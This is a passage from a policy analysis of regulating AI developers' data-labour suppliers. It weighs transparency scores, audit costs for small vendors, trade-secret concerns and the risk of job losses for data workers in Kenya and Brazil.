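Voluntary disclosure has been poor. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores developers on what they reveal about their models. Its first edition, in October 2023, had seven indicators on data labour, including wages, workers' locations, legal protections and outside partners. The ten developers it scored met only 17 per cent of these on average, and their average overall score was 37 out of 100.

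The overall average rose to 58 in 2024 but fell to 40 in the December 2025 edition, in which IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The set of companies and the indicators changed between editions, so part of the fall may reflect a harder test. The totals also cover much more than data labour, so they are not evidence that companies have become open about it, though one or two may have.

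Without this information, outsiders have to piece together the supply chain. Cen and colleagues started from 36 large model developers, so their map is less complete for companies further removed from those developers. A staffing firm that hires the people who use the models may be missing altogether.

### The case against extending duties to suppliers

Companies and some lawmakers object that such duties would cost too much, especially for small firms. Californian lawmakers wrote into SB 53 that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Many data vendors are small, so a fixed cost takes a larger share of their revenue. A $100,000 audit would take 10 per cent of the revenue of a vendor with $1 million in sales, but only 0.1 per cent for one with $100 million. If small vendors left the market, laboratories would depend even more on a few large ones, and a breach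 at one of these vendors would expose more of the laboratories' secrets.

Shared audits would reduce this cost. Of the 30 intermediaries that Silva identified, Amazon appeared to use 18, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. If the three companies each audited their own intermediaries separately, they would need 48 audits. If they accepted one another's results, they would need at most 30. A regulator could also exempt low-risk work. A vendor whose staff compare finished answers about cooking does not need the same checks as one whose red teamers use unfiltered models.

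Trade secrets are a harder problem, because competitors could tell from a list of vendors and tasks which skills a laboratory is buying data to improve. xAI sued California in December 2025 over AB 2013, arguing that the law forces it to give up trade secrets. The worry is reasonable, since laboratories already pay vendors far more for exclusive training environments.

Existing laws already offer ways for a regulator to check information without publishing it. All three American states let developers redact trade secrets from their published documents, provided they explain the redactions where they can and keep the full text for five years. Illinois also lets a developer require its auditor to read sensitive documents on the premises without taking notes. A developer could give a regulator or an auditor its list of vendors on the same terms. The public would still have to trust whoever read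 the list, and a regulator's copy would be another target for hackers.

The objection that stricter rules would eliminate jobs in poorer countries deserves more weight than companies' complaints about paperwork. Jobs at Sama raised young people's earnings considerably, and many people lost those jobs when Meta left. Kenyan politicians have taken this objection seriously. In 2024 Kenya's senate considered a bill that would have made outsourcing firms, rather than their foreign clients, answer claims by the firms' workers. Its supporters hoped to reassure investors after the cases against Meta.

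The risk that clients will move work to avoid a duty depends heavily on how lawmakers write it. If Kenya alone makes clients liable, a client can move the work to another country with low wages. If California or the EU requires a developer to check every supplier of high-risk work, wherever the supplier is, moving the work does not avoid the duty. The developer could still hire people at home, but the difference in wages makes that expensive. Dias put average pay for data work in Brazil at under $2 an hour, while the American raters surveyed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity had a median wage of $15. Even if oversight doubled the cost of an hour's work in Brazil to $4, that would be little more than a quarter of the American wage.

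This comparison leaves out managers, offices and differences in skill, and a laboratory might replace some labellers with AI instead of paying more for them. Some workers would probably lose their jobs, which would hurt them and their families, while most of the benefit of safer models would go to people elsewhere. A fair rule would make the laboratory pay for the checks it requires and stop it from passing the cost to the vendor with the thinnest margins.
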